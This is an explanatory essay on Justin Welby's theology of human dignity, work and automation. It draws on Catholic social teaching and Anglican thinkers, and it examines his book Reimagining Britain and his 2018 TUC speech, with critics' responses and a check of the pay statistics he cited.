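# Justin Welby on human dignity, work and automation

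## Welby and the Christian teaching on dignity and work

Justin Welby was Archbishop of Canterbury, the senior bishop of the Church of England and spiritual leader of the worldwide Anglican Communion, from March 2013 until January 2025. In speeches, articles and a book, he argued that people's worth does not depend on their economic output, and that a society should judge its markets and technology by whether they respect that worth. He took most of his vocabulary from Catholic social teaching, the Roman Catholic Church's teaching on economy and society. His idea of how an archbishop should use that teaching in public came largely from earlier Anglicans. He said little about automation, and mostly in passing, so anyone asking what his principles imply for a worker replaced by a machine has to infer much of the answer from the traditions he drew on.

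### From oil to Canterbury

Welby worked in the oil industry for eleven years before his ordination in 1992, rising to group treasurer of an exploration firm, according to IPPR's profile *The Most Revd and Rt Hon Justin Welby*. He became Dean of Liverpool in 2007 and Bishop of Durham in 2011. In 2012 and 2013 he sat on the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, which examined the conduct of British banks after the financial crisis. Long before that, he had concluded in his dissertation at theological college that companies can sin.

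Welby wanted the Church to take part in the economy rather than denounce it from outside. "It's much better to be involved," he told The Spectator Australia. He took this approach in his campaign against Wonga, a payday lender that charged annual rates above 5,000 per cent. In July 2013 he told the company's chief executive that the Church would try to compete it out of business by supporting credit unions, which are non-profit lenders owned by their members. Almost immediately, the Church had to admit that it held an indirect stake in Wonga. In an interview for the BBC's *Archbishop Justin Welby tells firms*, he affirmed the people who create wealth and said it was a sin to misuse the power that wealth brings.

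### The vocabulary

Welby's argument starts from the image of God, the teaching in Genesis 1 that God made human beings in God's own likeness. He uses "human dignity" to mean the equal worth of every person, which comes from God and does not depend on what that person produces or earns. A surgeon and a man who has never held a job have the same worth, and a hospital that treated the surgeon sooner because of her salary would be denying it. Leo XIII had already argued from likeness to equality in *Rerum Novarum* (1891), the encyclical (a papal letter to the Church) from which Catholics usually date their social teaching. He placed the divine likeness in the soul and found there "no difference between rich and poor, master and servant".

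In the lecture *Reimagining Britain*, Welby (2019) applied the Christian teaching on dignity to the banking crisis. The government had announced a £500 billion rescue for the banks in a single weekend, while Britain's old mining and heavy-industry districts had never received enough help to renew them. He thought that inequality alone could be contained and that injustice alone might be manageable, but that together they "deny the dignity of the human being" whom God made in his own likeness.

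The common good means the conditions in which every member of a community can flourish, as distinct from total or average prosperity. If a few residents of a town grow rich while the bus that everyone else takes to work stops running, average income may rise, but the common good still suffers. Noah Gould objects in *Justin Welby Reimagines A Poorer And Less Free Britain* that people have used the term to defend everything from progressive taxes to lighter environmental regulation, and that it easily becomes a justification for any pet policy. He has a point, because the definition offers no way to rank policies that abandon nobody, but it does rule out policies that raise total prosperity by abandoning some people.

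Solidarity is the duty to treat other people's welfare as bound up with one's own. Permanent dockers practise it when they refuse to sign a pay deal until it also covers casual workers. In the 2019 lecture, Welby preferred the word "interdependence", which was where he thought human strength lay.

Subsidiarity is the principle that decisions belong at the most local level able to take them well. A school can choose its own lunches, for example, but should not run its own tests of vaccine safety. Leo gave an early form of the principle, writing that public authority must step in when a harm "can in no other way be met or prevented", and that the law must go no further than the remedy requires. Subsidiarity is why Welby cares about what he calls intermediate institutions, the bodies between the individual and the state, including churches.

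According to the principle of the universal destination of goods, the world's goods are meant for everyone, which limits the claims of private property. For example, a farmer who owns the only well in a valley may not let his neighbours die of thirst in a drought. Leo distinguished the right to possess wealth from the right to use it as one likes, and told owners to give from what remained after meeting their own needs. Except in extreme cases, he considered this a duty of charity that human law does not enforce. Later popes applied the principle more strongly, as a limit on property itself.

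Gratuity is giving without expecting a return. Benedict XVI argued in *Caritas in Veritate* (2009) that ordinary economic life, and not only private life, depends on it. For example, an experienced mechanic who teaches an apprentice during her lunch breaks gives the garage training it needs, though nothing in her contract rewards her for it.

These principles sometimes conflict. Paul Vallely wrote in the Church Times in 2018 that human dignity and the common good can complement each other but can also be in tension, as can solidarity and subsidiarity. A national minimum wage, for example, protects the weakest workers everywhere but takes some decisions about pay away from the people who know the local trade.

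### What two popes taught about work

Melanie McDonagh wrote in *Justin Welby's social conscience*, shortly before Welby took office, that *Rerum Novarum* had influenced him profoundly. The encyclical's argument about wages shows what dignity adds to an ordinary theory of contract.

Leo argued that a wage must at least support "a frugal and well-behaved wage-earner", even if the worker has agreed to less. He opposed the view that, because wages rest on free consent, an employer who pays the agreed sum has done his whole duty. He replied that labour is both personal and necessary. It is personal because a worker's strength is his own, and if that were all, he could accept any wage or none. But it is also necessary because the poor have no other way to live, and preserving one's life is a duty. One can separate the two in thought but not in fact, so a worker who accepts less than a wage he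 can live on, out of need or fear, is a victim of force. Leo went further and denied that anyone may consent to treatment that defeats the purpose of his existence.

Critics have long objected to the language of dignity. Jon Cruddas, a Labour MP sympathetic to Catholic teaching, cites one of them in his lecture *Just Working* (2023), the bioethicist Ruth Macklin, who called dignity "a useless concept in medical ethics". In Leo's argument, at least, the concept is useful because it limits what people may bargain away. A theory based on consent alone can reach a similar result only by showing that poverty made the consent unfree. Leo argued that as well, so his case on wages does not depend on his theology.

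Leo XIII wanted boards and workers' societies to settle hours and safety, which vary by trade and place, with the state only as a backstop. He argued that workers had a natural right to form unions, and that a state that forbade them would contradict the principle of its own existence, since citizens form a state out of the same impulse to associate. He was not a socialist. He held private property sacred, thought inequality of condition permanent, and believed women were naturally fitted for work at home.

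Ninety years later, in *Laborem Exercens*, John Paul II (1981) listed the spread of automation through industry among the changes that many experts expected to affect work as much as the industrial revolution had. In response, he distinguished work in the objective sense, which covers the product and the tools and techniques behind it, from work in the subjective sense, which is the activity of a person. In a bakery's night shift, the objective side includes the five hundred loaves produced, and the subjective side is the baker using her skill and judgement, perhaps growing in both or being worn down. For John Paul the subjective side comes first, because the worth of work depends chiefly on the fact that a person does it.

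From this John Paul II derived the priority of labour over capital. He used "capital" to mean things that earlier labour produced, such as machines, buildings and money. People are the cause of production and capital is their instrument, so an economy that treats workers as one more input has the order backwards. This principle puts persons above things. It does not set workers above owners as a class, and he insisted that "living, actual people" stand behind both labour and capital.

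John Paul II called the growth of technology "an advantageous and positive phenomenon", on condition that the objective side of work does not dominate the subjective. In the passage that Cruddas quotes, he says this can happen, for example, when machines take away all personal satisfaction or deprive many workers of the jobs they had.

Cruddas also quotes Pope Francis, who said in 2013, "We get dignity from work." Taken literally, that would mean a redundant worker has lost some dignity, which contradicts the belief that people are made in the image of God. The two statements are consistent only if "dignity" has two senses: a worth that nobody can lose, and a standing in one's own eyes and other people's that good work supports and bad work or idleness can damage. Welby's case depends on the first sense, though most of the harm that automation might do would be to people's standing.

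### The Anglican line

Anglicans had their own social tradition and did not simply adopt the papal teaching. McDonagh reports that Henry Scott Holland, a leading Anglican socialist of the 1890s, heard in *Rerum Novarum* "the voice of some old-world life". Holland's tradition went back to F. D. Maurice, the theologian who helped found Christian Socialism in 1848. Maurice taught that Christ is already the head of every human being, so fellowship is the true condition of society and cut-throat competition denies it. He and his friends put this into practice with co-operative workshops and a college for working men.

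The economic historian R. H. Tawney used the moral claim to judge institutions. In *The Acquisitive Society* (1920), he argued that property and profit are justified by the service they perform, and that industrial Britain rewarded ownership whether or not it served anyone. He had written in a private notebook that belief in human equality requires belief in God. Many secular egalitarians would disagree, and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948) affirms equal dignity without mentioning God.

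William Temple, Tawney's friend and Archbishop of Canterbury from 1942 to 1944, supplied the method. His *Christianity and Social Order* (1942) starts from doctrine about God and human nature. From this he drew three social principles, which Tan's *William Temple's Doctrine of the Will* (2022) lists as freedom, fellowship and service. In an appendix he set out broader aims for the country, including decent housing for every child, a living wage and some form of representation for workers. These aims have become known as middle axioms, general goals that stop short of detailed policy. The Church of England theologian Malcolm Brown points out in Lincoln Cathedral's *Just Church* (2022) that Temple never used the term.

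The argument for representation at work is roughly that God made people free and for fellowship, so a workplace should not treat them only as labour, and workers should have a voice in running it. Temple did not say whether that voice should take the form of a works council, seats on the board or stronger unions, which is a matter of policy. Bradstock (2022), in *William Temple, Christianity and Social Order*, quotes his comparison that the Church may remind an engineer to build a safe bridge but has no standing to say whether the design is safe.

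Bradstock finds Temple's list bland. He argues that every mainstream politician of the 1940s could have accepted it, because they disagreed about means, and Temple had excluded theologians from those disagreements. Brown, in the Lincoln Cathedral lecture, sees a related decline in later Church reports, where the theology shrank to an apologetic appendix to other people's expertise. The charge of blandness is strong on housing but weaker on work, because giving workers a voice is still a contested aim in Britain. Theresa May promised in 2016 to put employees on company boards, but dropped the compulsion within months.

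Welby takes his principles from Catholic teaching. *The Common Good* (Church of England, 2014), a paper for the General Synod, the Church's national assembly, concedes that these principles are more fully developed in Catholic thought than in Anglican thought. Temple gives him a precedent for addressing the whole nation and a rule about leaving policy choices to experts. Maurice's influence is at most indirect. In *How to build a new Beveridge*, Welby (2021) named as his models Tawney, Temple and William Beveridge, whose 1942 report shaped the welfare state. He left it to experts there to rank a universal income, a safety net tied to earnings and higher sick pay, much as Temple would have done. He was less restrained in his book, which builds on its own scheme of values. Baker (2018) observes in *Finding Hope in a Post-Brexit Future?* that each chapter ends in policy recommendations.

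### A warehouse replaces half its staff

Suppose a warehouse employs 200 people and the owner replaces 100 of them with robots. Each of the 100 earned £25,000 a year, so the wage bill falls by £2.5 million. The robots cost £1 million a year, which leaves the owner £1.5 million better off.

Someone who cared only about total income would ask how much the 100 earn elsewhere. Once they recover more than £1 million between them, total income is higher with the robots than without, even if the workers as a group are still well over £1 million a year poorer. The common good is a stricter test because it requires that each of the 100 still has the means to live decently and take part in the life of the town. But it sets no deadline for this, and no rate for weighing their loss against cheaper goods for thousands of other households, some of them poor.

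The doctrine that people are made in the image of God allows for the use of the robots. Lifting heavy boxes all night damages people's backs, and a machine that takes over the lifting may benefit the people who did it. But the doctrine rules out treating staff like worn-out equipment, for example by dismissing them by text message on the morning the robots arrive. It applies equally to the 100 who stay, if software now times their every step. They are also easier to threaten, and if they accept less than a living wage for fear that more robots will follow, Leo's argument applies to them.

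Under John Paul's principle of the priority of labour, the robots are an instrument, and their owner must justify them by what they do for people. But if the owner is a pension fund, there are people on both sides, including retired people, and the priority of persons over things does not settle whose interests should come first.

Solidarity applies to workers as well as the owner. Those who keep their jobs might accept shorter hours so that fewer colleagues have to go, but the principle doesn't specify how much pay they should give up. Under subsidiarity, the warehouse's managers, staff and any union should discuss the problem first. Retraining may require the local college. If every competitor is automating, a single firm that holds back could lose its contracts, and then only national rules will help. People who agree on the principle will often disagree about which level is "able" to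 act, which is a question of fact.

The universal destination of goods limits the owner's claim to the £1.5 million. John Paul derived from it a duty to support unemployed workers and their families, but he did not say how generous the support should be or whether it should come from tax, severance pay or shares in the firm. Gratuity might lead a manager to spend months finding jobs for former staff, with no gain to herself. No law can require this, because a gift must be given freely, so the 100 workers cannot count on it in place of unemployment pay.

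Applied to this case, Temple's method would produce only an aim, perhaps that no worker should bear the cost of automation alone. Welby could easily endorse that. Choosing between a tax on robots and a levy for retraining would require a forecast of how quickly the 100 workers would find jobs, which is a question for labour economists.

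## Reimagining Britain: values for the economy

Welby made his fullest case about the economy in *Reimagining Britain: Foundations for Hope*, published in March 2018 and revised in April 2021. Only one of its eleven chapters is about economics and finance. Others cover subjects such as family, schools, climate change and migration.

### A remaking on the scale of 1945

Welby's book argues, according to its publisher, that Britain faces a remaking as large as that of 1945, which will happen either deliberately or by accident, "and thus badly". The post-war remaking produced the National Health Service (NHS) and the modern welfare state. Welby thought the 2008 financial crisis and then Brexit would force changes just as large. By 2018 economic output had passed its earlier peak, but he called the growth lost in the meantime enormous and the psychological damage greater still, in a passage quoted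 in the Church Times' *Archbishop Welby warns of moral and economic failure of the UK* (2018). He expected the remaking to take generations and to be "far more complicated than after 1945", according to Christian Today's *Justin Welby's 'Reimagining Britain'*.

In an article on the website of the Archbishop of Canterbury (2018), Welby warned that if Britain let things take their course, the consequences for the poor would be dire. Many economists would reply that much of what has made poor people better off came about without anyone designing it. His main evidence for design is the post-war settlement. In an interview for the Church Times' *Archbishop of Canterbury reexamines the state of the nation in new book* (2018), he said those reforms resulted from Keynes's rethinking of economics. If so, the country needed a new economic theory as well as shared values, and no reviewer credits the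 book with such a theory.

In the 2019 William Temple lecture, Welby raised a harder difficulty, the historian Walter Scheidel's argument in *The Great Leveler* (2017) that only catastrophes such as wars and plagues have ever reduced inequality by much. Welby called this pessimistic and replied that apocalypse is not the Church's answer, because the Church began with crucifixion and the washing of feet. This reply may tell Christians how to behave, but it doesn't answer Scheidel's historical argument, and Welby's main example of a successful remaking followed a world war. In his 2021 article for *Prospect*, Welby found the parallel with 1945 starker than before because Covid-19 had left the country "on the ashes of disaster", which rather supports Scheidel.

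### Community, courage and stability

To steer the change, Welby proposes three values, which he summarises on pages 59 and 60 as community, courage and stability. Each has three or four others under it, and Baker lists those under stability as reconciliation, resilience and sustainability. In the Prospect article, Welby described courage as the boldness to reimagine and to work with people one disagrees with. By then he was calling community "cohesion", the assurance that "we are all in it together". George Osborne, the Conservative chancellor, had used almost the same words to defend the spending cuts that Welby attacks in his book, so the value alone does very little to determine policy.

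Baker also explains how Welby thinks people acquire values. People discern them in what they already do, and a government cannot impose them. These practices form virtues, which then shape and motivate what people do next. Suppose the members of a credit union make a habit of hearing out any borrower who misses a payment before taking action. After a few years, they may realise that they value patience with one another. Some will have become patient people and will run the union differently as a result.

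Welby calls the deepest values "deep magic", a phrase from C. S. Lewis's *The Lion, the Witch and the Wardrobe*, and describes them as "the force that drives us forward and corrects our errors". He contrasts them with the "false magic" of financial markets, whose promises of a happier life have no connection with any reality but their own. Baker admires the metaphor and thinks it conveys more than the clunky language of middle axioms did.

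The School of Theology's *Book review* is more critical. It argues that Welby hardly examines the idea of a value, and asks what makes the Christian values of the past superior to the neo-liberal values of the present when they conflict. An employer who wants to make dismissal easier could appeal to courage and resilience. Welby relies largely on history in his answer, saying that Britain "grew from Christian roots" and should rediscover the story that shaped it. But the same past includes children working in cotton mills, and a long history doesn't make a value right. Welby needs a standard for choosing the good parts of the tradition, and the only one he has is the doctrine that every person bears the image of God.

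Many of his readers do not believe that doctrine. In *Justin Welby needs to get off the fence*, Theo Hobson finds "evasion and muddle" at this point, though he considers the discussions of housing and finance acute. Hobson suspects that Welby wants to blame Britain's troubles on its loss of Christian values but does not dare to say so. In the passage he quotes, Welby asks for "a generous and hospitable meta-narrative" within which competing truths can coexist, and suggests that Christianity could provide it. An atheist might reasonably ask why Christianity should be the one to do so. Welby has a better reply in his 2018 article, where he writes that "believers and non-believers alike" led the post-war reforms. People can agree to build a health service without agreeing on why human beings matter, though this helps only while they agree on what to build.

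The theologian Ian Paul objects from the opposite side in Psephizo's *What does it take to reimagine Britain?*. He asks why Welby leans on Catholic social teaching rather than the Quaker writer Richard Foster, the Mennonites, or simply the opening of Psalm 24, "The earth is the Lord's". But Welby quoted that verse himself when he introduced the book to readers of Christian Today, and Catholic teaching bases the universal destination of goods on much the same belief. Catholic teaching also includes more than a century of argument about wages and firms.

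### A totality and not an average

Welby defines the common good by "the totality of flourishing in a group", not by averages. Noah Gould quotes this as the book's most precise definition in the Acton Institute's *Justin Welby reimagines poorer and less free Britain* (2018). Welby must mean the whole group, with nobody left out, though "totality" awkwardly suggests a sum. A sum would make his contrast with averages empty, because in a group of fixed size the two rise and fall together.

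Gould thinks the definition leads to sameness of outcome. It doesn't have to, because people can all flourish on unequal incomes. As evidence, Gould says that Welby would mandate equal house prices in town and country, which would cause shortages in cities such as London. Such a mandate probably would cause shortages, but in the passage that Christian Today quotes, Welby only wants the government to let house prices "stabilise", a much weaker demand.

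Gould has a stronger point about Welby's description of economics as "values expressed in numbers". The phrase describes a government budget quite well, but it fails as a definition of economics because economists also study trade-offs, including trade-offs in things without a price, such as time. Welby did weigh costs in practice, accepting in the 2019 lecture that the bank rescue had been necessary because letting the banks fail would have cost far more.

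Gould's deepest objection is that the duty to care for the poor falls on individuals and churches, and that an act the state compels has less moral value than a free one. But Welby's case for free medical care is that all patients are equal before God, and treatment does a patient the same good whether taxes or gifts pay for it. Gould could still argue that the state provides care badly, and he points to NHS waiting lists. Welby himself says that the NHS "lacks coherence", so their remaining disagreement is partly about the evidence on health systems.

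### The chapter on economics and finance

The sixth chapter is titled "Economics and Finance – Serving and Inspiring". Welby states its principle in his 2018 article, where he writes that human dignity demands that "economics is made for people, not people for economics". The wording echoes Jesus's saying about the Sabbath, and the idea is close to John Paul II's principle that persons have priority over things.

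Welby draws on the parable of the talents in Matthew 25, in which a master leaves money with three servants. Two double theirs by trading, while the third buries his, and the master takes it away and gives it to the servant who has most. Paul, citing page 152, begs readers ("please, please, PLEASE") to accept that the story is about the treasure of God's kingdom, not economic policy or the use of one's abilities. Even on an economic reading, the parable is an odd choice for a writer worried about inequality, since the servant with least ends up with nothing. The chapter would lose little without the parable, because Welby's case for dignity starts from Genesis.

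The parable does suit his respect for enterprise. Peter Selby, a former Bishop of Worcester, notes in his Church Times review that Welby commends competition as virtuous in the book. In his article, Welby welcomes growth and "disciplined and properly behaving markets". In the 2019 lecture he said this discipline should come from moral rules outside the market. He read Adam Smith as holding that the market's invisible hand worked only in a world with such rules. People who treat the market as a god, Welby said, get one with "all the morals of Zeus and all the mercy of Pluto".

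Welby's main complaint about the British economy is its dependence on finance, which he calls a "monocrop". An economy that relies on one industry, like a farm that relies on one crop, is badly exposed when it fails, as finance did in 2008. Paul, who thinks Welby knows this subject well, finds the chapter's statistics on the sector's growth and its effect on pay inequality shocking. In the lecture, Welby said that the government's outstanding support for the banks still stood at £46 billion in March 2018, and that its continuing guarantee to the largest banks was worth about £30 billion a year in lower interest costs. Estimates of that subsidy vary widely by method, but his argument depends only on it being large, because he objects to an industry that can keep its profits and pass its losses to the public.

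Welby is harshest about austerity, the programme of public spending cuts that began in 2010. He calls it "a theory for the rich and a reality of suffering for the poor". His criticism is consistent with his praise of competition, because competition makes some firms fail and some people redundant. A country that encourages competition therefore has to support the people who lose out, and spending cuts weaken that support.

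Welby's remedies are less distinct than his diagnosis. Gould lists greater redistribution of income and less reliance on banking. Rod Liddle (2018), in *Book review*, found only one moral imperative in the whole book, that the government should spend more money. The School of Theology finds some specific proposals, such as Community Transformation Boards to oversee the social value of housing projects (page 135), but says that Welby generally describes what a policy should contain and leaves others to write it. It would have liked an appendix of proposals like Temple's. Reaction's *Book review* recalls *Faith in the City*, the 1985 report commissioned by Archbishop Robert Runcie, which made 61 recommendations, 38 of them to the Church. Selby calls the book "profoundly welcome" but complains of a "terrible want of imagination" and doubts that incremental proposals will be enough.

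Baker defends the recommendations as well supported by research and praises the balance between vision and pragmatism. Welby's own defence was that he had not tried to set out a political programme. This defence is weaker here than it would be for most books by archbishops, because he argues that the alternative to design is an accident in which the poor suffer most. Readers who accept this will want more detail about the design. The work on housing has progressed furthest. An Archbishops' Commission on Housing, Church and Community reported in February 2021, while Welby pursued pay and employment mainly through the IPPR's Commission on Economic Justice.

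### Technology and paid work

None of the eleven chapter titles mentions technology or employment. Paul was surprised that the book's account of recent British history does not refer to the internet, and he thought its treatment of finance should have discussed how trading algorithms react to one another and could destabilise markets. No other reviewer comes closer to discussing automation, and the point is Paul's rather than Welby's. Paul, Baker, Selby, Gould and Liddle do not report any argument by Welby about machines replacing workers. Liddle does commend Welby on a related subject, the schools that leave poor white children least equipped to find decent jobs in a modern economy.

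The 2021 edition responded to Covid-19 and Brexit. The Church Times' *Learn lessons of Covid-19 or society will suffer, warns Welby* (2021) includes a passage from the new introduction, in which Welby says "the need for a new economy is clear" and calls for changes in education and infrastructure. He also wants a renewal of national purpose that reflects "the technological, social, moral and religious contexts", which is the passage's only reference to technology.

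Welby partly answered Paul's objection about the internet in the 2019 lecture. The Church Times' *Valuable and vicious* (2019) reported him saying that social media gave a voice to the voiceless and company to the housebound, but also encouraged people to be more vicious than they would be face to face. He said technological change in general offered great potential, and major risks "if not handled with care". He did not mention automation or artificial intelligence, and his examples were about how people talk to each other, not how they earn a living.

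Welby came closer to addressing automation in the Prospect article. He wrote that the pandemic had compressed a decade of expected change into months, and that technology had transformed how people live and work. He said the urgent task was to ensure that its benefits did not "accelerate the privilege of one group while leaving the rest behind". He warned that zero-hours contracts, which guarantee no minimum hours, and the gig economy, where people are paid by the task, could make poverty among working people harder to reduce. He added that labour should always be approached in a way that "foregrounds its human worth". He did not connect his points about technology and insecure work into an account of how automation affects jobs.

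A reader can still apply the book's principles. Suppose a call centre is the largest employer in a former mining town, and software takes over most of the calls. Welby's praise of competition implies that the company has done nothing wrong merely by adopting a cheaper method. Under his definition of the common good, the country must still care what happens to 600 former staff, even if a million customers get quicker service. His warning about monocrops applies to a town that relies on one large employer as much as to the City of London, and it would have been more useful ten years earlier, when the council welcomed the call centre. If the choice really is between design and accident, someone should have planned for the closure. The book gives no rule for deciding whether that was the company's job, the council's or the Treasury's, or how much each should pay.

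## The 2018 speech to the Trades Union Congress

Welby spoke most directly about work on 12 September 2018 in Manchester, at the 150th annual meeting of the Trades Union Congress (TUC), the federation of trade unions in England and Wales. An Archbishop of Canterbury first met the TUC in 1879, and the last to address it before Welby was George Carey in 1997, according to the Church Times' *Five years ago, Welby shamed Wonga. Now he names Amazon* (2018). The delegates gave Welby a standing ovation, but Conservative MPs and several newspapers were much less pleased.

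### The argument in steps

Welby spoke as a preacher and kept returning to the prophet Amos's call for justice to "roll down like waters". But the transcript, which the Church's diocese for the Isle of Man published as the Diocese of Sodor and Man's *Archbishop of Canterbury's speech at the TUC*, contains an argument that can be set out in six steps:

1. Justice is God's nature, and human beings are responsible for bringing it about.
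2. God made all people in God's own image, so they are equal.
3. To "treat labour as mere resource, like capital" diminishes human dignity and so denies that equality.
4. Casual work on the docks treated people this way, and the gig economy and zero-hours contracts do so again.
5. Workers cannot resist a powerful employer alone, but a union can speak for them.
6. So workers need unions wherever they are vulnerable, including in the gig economy and in industries that are automating.

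Welby based the claim about justice on Amos and on the Magnificat, Mary's song in Luke's Gospel, in which God brings down the powerful and feeds the hungry. An atheist cannot accept that claim, or the claim about God's image, but can still believe that people are equal. Welby told the TUC in an interview before the congress that he believed people are equal because each person is of infinite value to God.

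To show what is wrong with treating labour as a resource, Welby needs a stronger claim than equality: that every person has a worth that makes it wrong to use them only as an input. A firm that regarded its directors and cleaners alike as replaceable inputs would still be treating them equally. Christians can base the stronger claim on the belief that people are made in the image of God, and many other people would accept it on the grounds given by Immanuel Kant, who held that one must never treat a person merely as a means. The rest of the argument is about how employers behave and what unions achieve, and does not depend on religious belief.

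Welby cited the TUC's own history as evidence of the power of unions and against Walter Scheidel's thesis that only catastrophes reduce inequality. This is a better answer to Scheidel than the one in his 2019 lecture, because it at least offers another historical cause. Over the past century, the share of British income going to the richest 1 per cent fell as union membership rose, and rose again as membership declined. But the closure of mines and factories may have contributed to both the decline in membership and the rise in the top share, and Scheidel argues that the world wars increased union membership.

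### Dockers and couriers

Welby had been Dean of Liverpool, where, he said, "the bitterness of the docks remained". For much of the twentieth century, foremen looked over the gathered dockers, picked the men they wanted for that day or half-day, and sent the others home without pay. Welby said that John McDonnell, then Labour's shadow chancellor, knew about this from his father. He called the gig economy and zero-hours contracts "simply the reincarnation of an ancient evil". The TUC's *A future that works for working people* (2018) had already drawn a similar comparison between dockers and Uber drivers.

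The comparison works best on risk, because dockers went unpaid on quiet days, as couriers do now. It works less well on control, since couriers can switch to another app, while dockers could only wait at the gate. Welby also conflated gig work with zero-hours contracts. Gig companies often classify people as self-employed, which deprives them of most employment rights, whereas staff on zero-hours contracts are normally entitled to the minimum wage and paid holiday.

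The docks also have a history of automation, which Welby left out. Dockers won permanent employment in 1967, just as shipping containers were starting to replace loading cargo by hand. The number of registered dockers fell from more than 50,000 in the late 1960s to fewer than 10,000 in 1989. Their unions secured severance payments and job guarantees for the men already on the register, but could not save the jobs, and some of the trade moved to ports outside the scheme. This suggests that a union can do a lot for workers displaced by machines, but much less for people who would otherwise have been hired later.

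### The lines on automation

Welby mentioned automation only twice. He first included "industries being automated" in his list of places that must have unions. Later, after referring to the TUC's paper on the future of work, he said, "We embrace automation and risk losing human dignity." He added that unions would negotiate through change and keep everyone's attention on the dignity of the person. To do so, they needed members in the affected parts of the economy, "which will be almost all of it".

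In these lines Welby spoke of a risk but did not oppose automation. He expected unions to bargain over new technology, not block it. He did not explain how automation threatens dignity, but he must have meant people's standing or the respect they receive, not their God-given worth.

This could happen in at least three ways, and each calls for a different response. A worker might lose her job and need an income and perhaps retraining. She might keep it but have software time her every movement, in which case a union could negotiate limits on the monitoring. Or a machine might replace human contact, as when a care home buys a device to keep residents company, and the people harmed would include residents, whom no union represents. Welby's previous sentences were about having "information but not affection" and communication without conversation, so he may have been thinking mainly of lost contact.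 He left out the harmful work that machines can take over.

The TUC was more specific, wanting employers to introduce technology only with workers' consent, through agreements with unions, and to share the gains through higher pay and shorter hours, eventually a four-day week. Welby referred to the paper without endorsing any of these proposals.

### Two sets of pay figures

Welby said that for people on lower incomes, real earnings (earnings after inflation) had risen by just 1.7 per cent in almost twenty years. Citing a BBC report from that morning, he added that they were 7 per cent lower than at the 2008 crash. The report was almost certainly *Workers are £800 a year poorer post-crisis*, where the 7 per cent fall is for people in their thirties, whatever their income. The fall for workers as a whole was 3 per cent.

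The figure of 1.7 per cent is harder to trace. The Institute for Fiscal Studies (IFS), which did the BBC's analysis, published growth rates that imply a rise of about 14 per cent in median real earnings between 1997 and 2017, most of it before 2002. Because these rates are for median earnings, they do not directly test a claim about low earners. A month before the speech, IZA World of Labor's *As average employee pay stagnates, UK executives take home record wages* (2018) had given 1.7 per cent as the rise in average pay over a single year, before adjusting for inflation, and Welby may have confused the two. The incomes of poorer households had in fact risen since the crash. The IFS found a 9 per cent rise for the poorest fifth between 2007–08 and 2016–17, helped by higher employment, and a 2 per cent fall for the richest fifth.

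Welby was right that the pay of chief executives in the FTSE 100, the largest companies on the London stock market, had risen by 11 per cent. The High Pay Centre, a think tank, found that their median pay rose from £3.53 million in 2016 to £3.93 million in 2017. But he compared this one-year rise with changes in other people's pay over ten or twenty years. Comparing it with the 2 per cent rise in full-time workers' median pay in the same year would have made his point more fairly.

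### The commission's programme

A week earlier, on 5 September, the progressive think tank IPPR had published *Prosperity and Justice* (2018), the final report of its Commission on Economic Justice. The commission's 22 members included Welby, the TUC's general secretary, the head of the consultancy McKinsey and a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind. The TUC and the City of London Corporation were among its funders. The members endorsed the "broad thrust" of the report but not necessarily "every word or recommendation", so its proposals are evidence of Welby's own views only if he repeated them elsewhere.

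| Subject | Welby in the speech | The IPPR commission |
|---|---|---|
| Automation | Unions in industries that are automating | Faster automation, agreements between firms and unions, and a fund to retrain displaced workers |
| Insecure work | An "ancient evil"; unions in the gig economy | No ban on zero-hours contracts, but higher pay for unguaranteed hours, two weeks' notice of shifts and a right to a regular contract for people who work regular hours |
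| Pay | "Genuine living wages", with no figure | A minimum wage of £8.75 an hour (£10.20 in London) from the age of 21 |
| Unions | "A new unionisation" | A trial of automatic union enrolment in the gig economy, and collective bargaining for half of all workers by 2030 |
| Technology firms | A tax system under which they pay their share | A regulator for the largest digital platforms, and more power to block mergers that harm innovation |

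The commission was more enthusiastic about automation than Welby. It pointed out that Britain had 71 robots for every 10,000 manufacturing workers, compared with 309 in Germany, and argued that the slow adoption of technology held back productivity and pay. It wanted a new public body, with about £100 million a year, to help smaller firms catch up. It did not expect mass unemployment. Its main fear was inequality, because when a machine takes over a task, the income from that task can pass from the worker to the machine's owner. IPPR estimated that jobs that could feasibly be automated accounted for £290 billion of earnings, a third of all pay from work. The commission therefore also wanted to spread the ownership of capital more widely. Welby could consistently support all of these proposals, although his speech did not imply them.

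On zero-hours contracts, the commission proposed a minimum wage 20 per cent higher for any hours not specified in the contract. Suppose a shop assistant is guaranteed 10 hours a week but usually works 25. On the commission's basic rate of £8.75, her 15 extra hours would pay £10.50 each, so she would earn £26.25 more a week than if all her hours were guaranteed. The shop could avoid the extra cost by writing those hours into her contract. The proposal would make employers pay more for insecure hours but still let those who need the flexibility use them, which is hard to reconcile with calling such contracts evil.

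### Do people choose zero-hours work?

Within days, reporters found that two cathedrals, Gloucester and Norwich, were using zero-hours contracts. The Dean of Norwich, Jane Hedges, replied in Premier's *Cathedrals respond to zero hour contracts revelations* that her staff, such as students and retired people, chose these contracts because they suited their lives.

Some evidence supports her view. When McDonald's tried offering fixed hours to its British zero-hours staff, about 80 per cent of those in the trial kept their flexible contracts, and in 2017 the company extended the offer across the country. But a TUC poll in the same year found that two-thirds of zero-hours workers would prefer guaranteed hours, and only a quarter preferred the contracts they had. The TUC campaigns against these contracts, and McDonald's employs many students, so neither result is conclusive for the whole workforce.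 The Office for National Statistics counted about 1.1 million people on zero-hours contracts in late 2024, roughly one worker in thirty.

Even if only a third of them wanted guaranteed hours, that would be more than 350,000 people. Leo XIII's argument about consent applies to people who accept insecure work because they can find nothing else, but not to a retired teacher who enjoys occasional shifts in a cathedral café. Welby's criticism is sound if he meant contracts that employers impose on people who need regular hours, but he condemned the whole category.

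### Jenkins on the archbishop's mandate

Simon Jenkins raised a different objection in The Guardian's *God aside, for whom does Justin Welby speak?* (2018). He noted that only 15 per cent of Britons call themselves Anglican, and said that Welby had consulted nobody except God. Jenkins also said that Welby wanted a ban on the gig economy, a living wage of £8.75 and the end of Universal Credit, the benefit that was replacing six older ones. The speech contains none of these demands. The £8.75 figure came from the commission. According to The Independent's *Archbishop of Canterbury calls for halt of Universal Credit rollout*, Welby discussed Universal Credit only in answer to a question afterwards, and said that ministers should stop extending it if they could not get it right.

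An archbishop, like a columnist, needs no mandate to make an argument. Jenkins has a stronger argument about the 26 bishops in the House of Lords, because they vote on employment law without being elected. But that is a reason to reform the Lords regardless of which side the bishops take.

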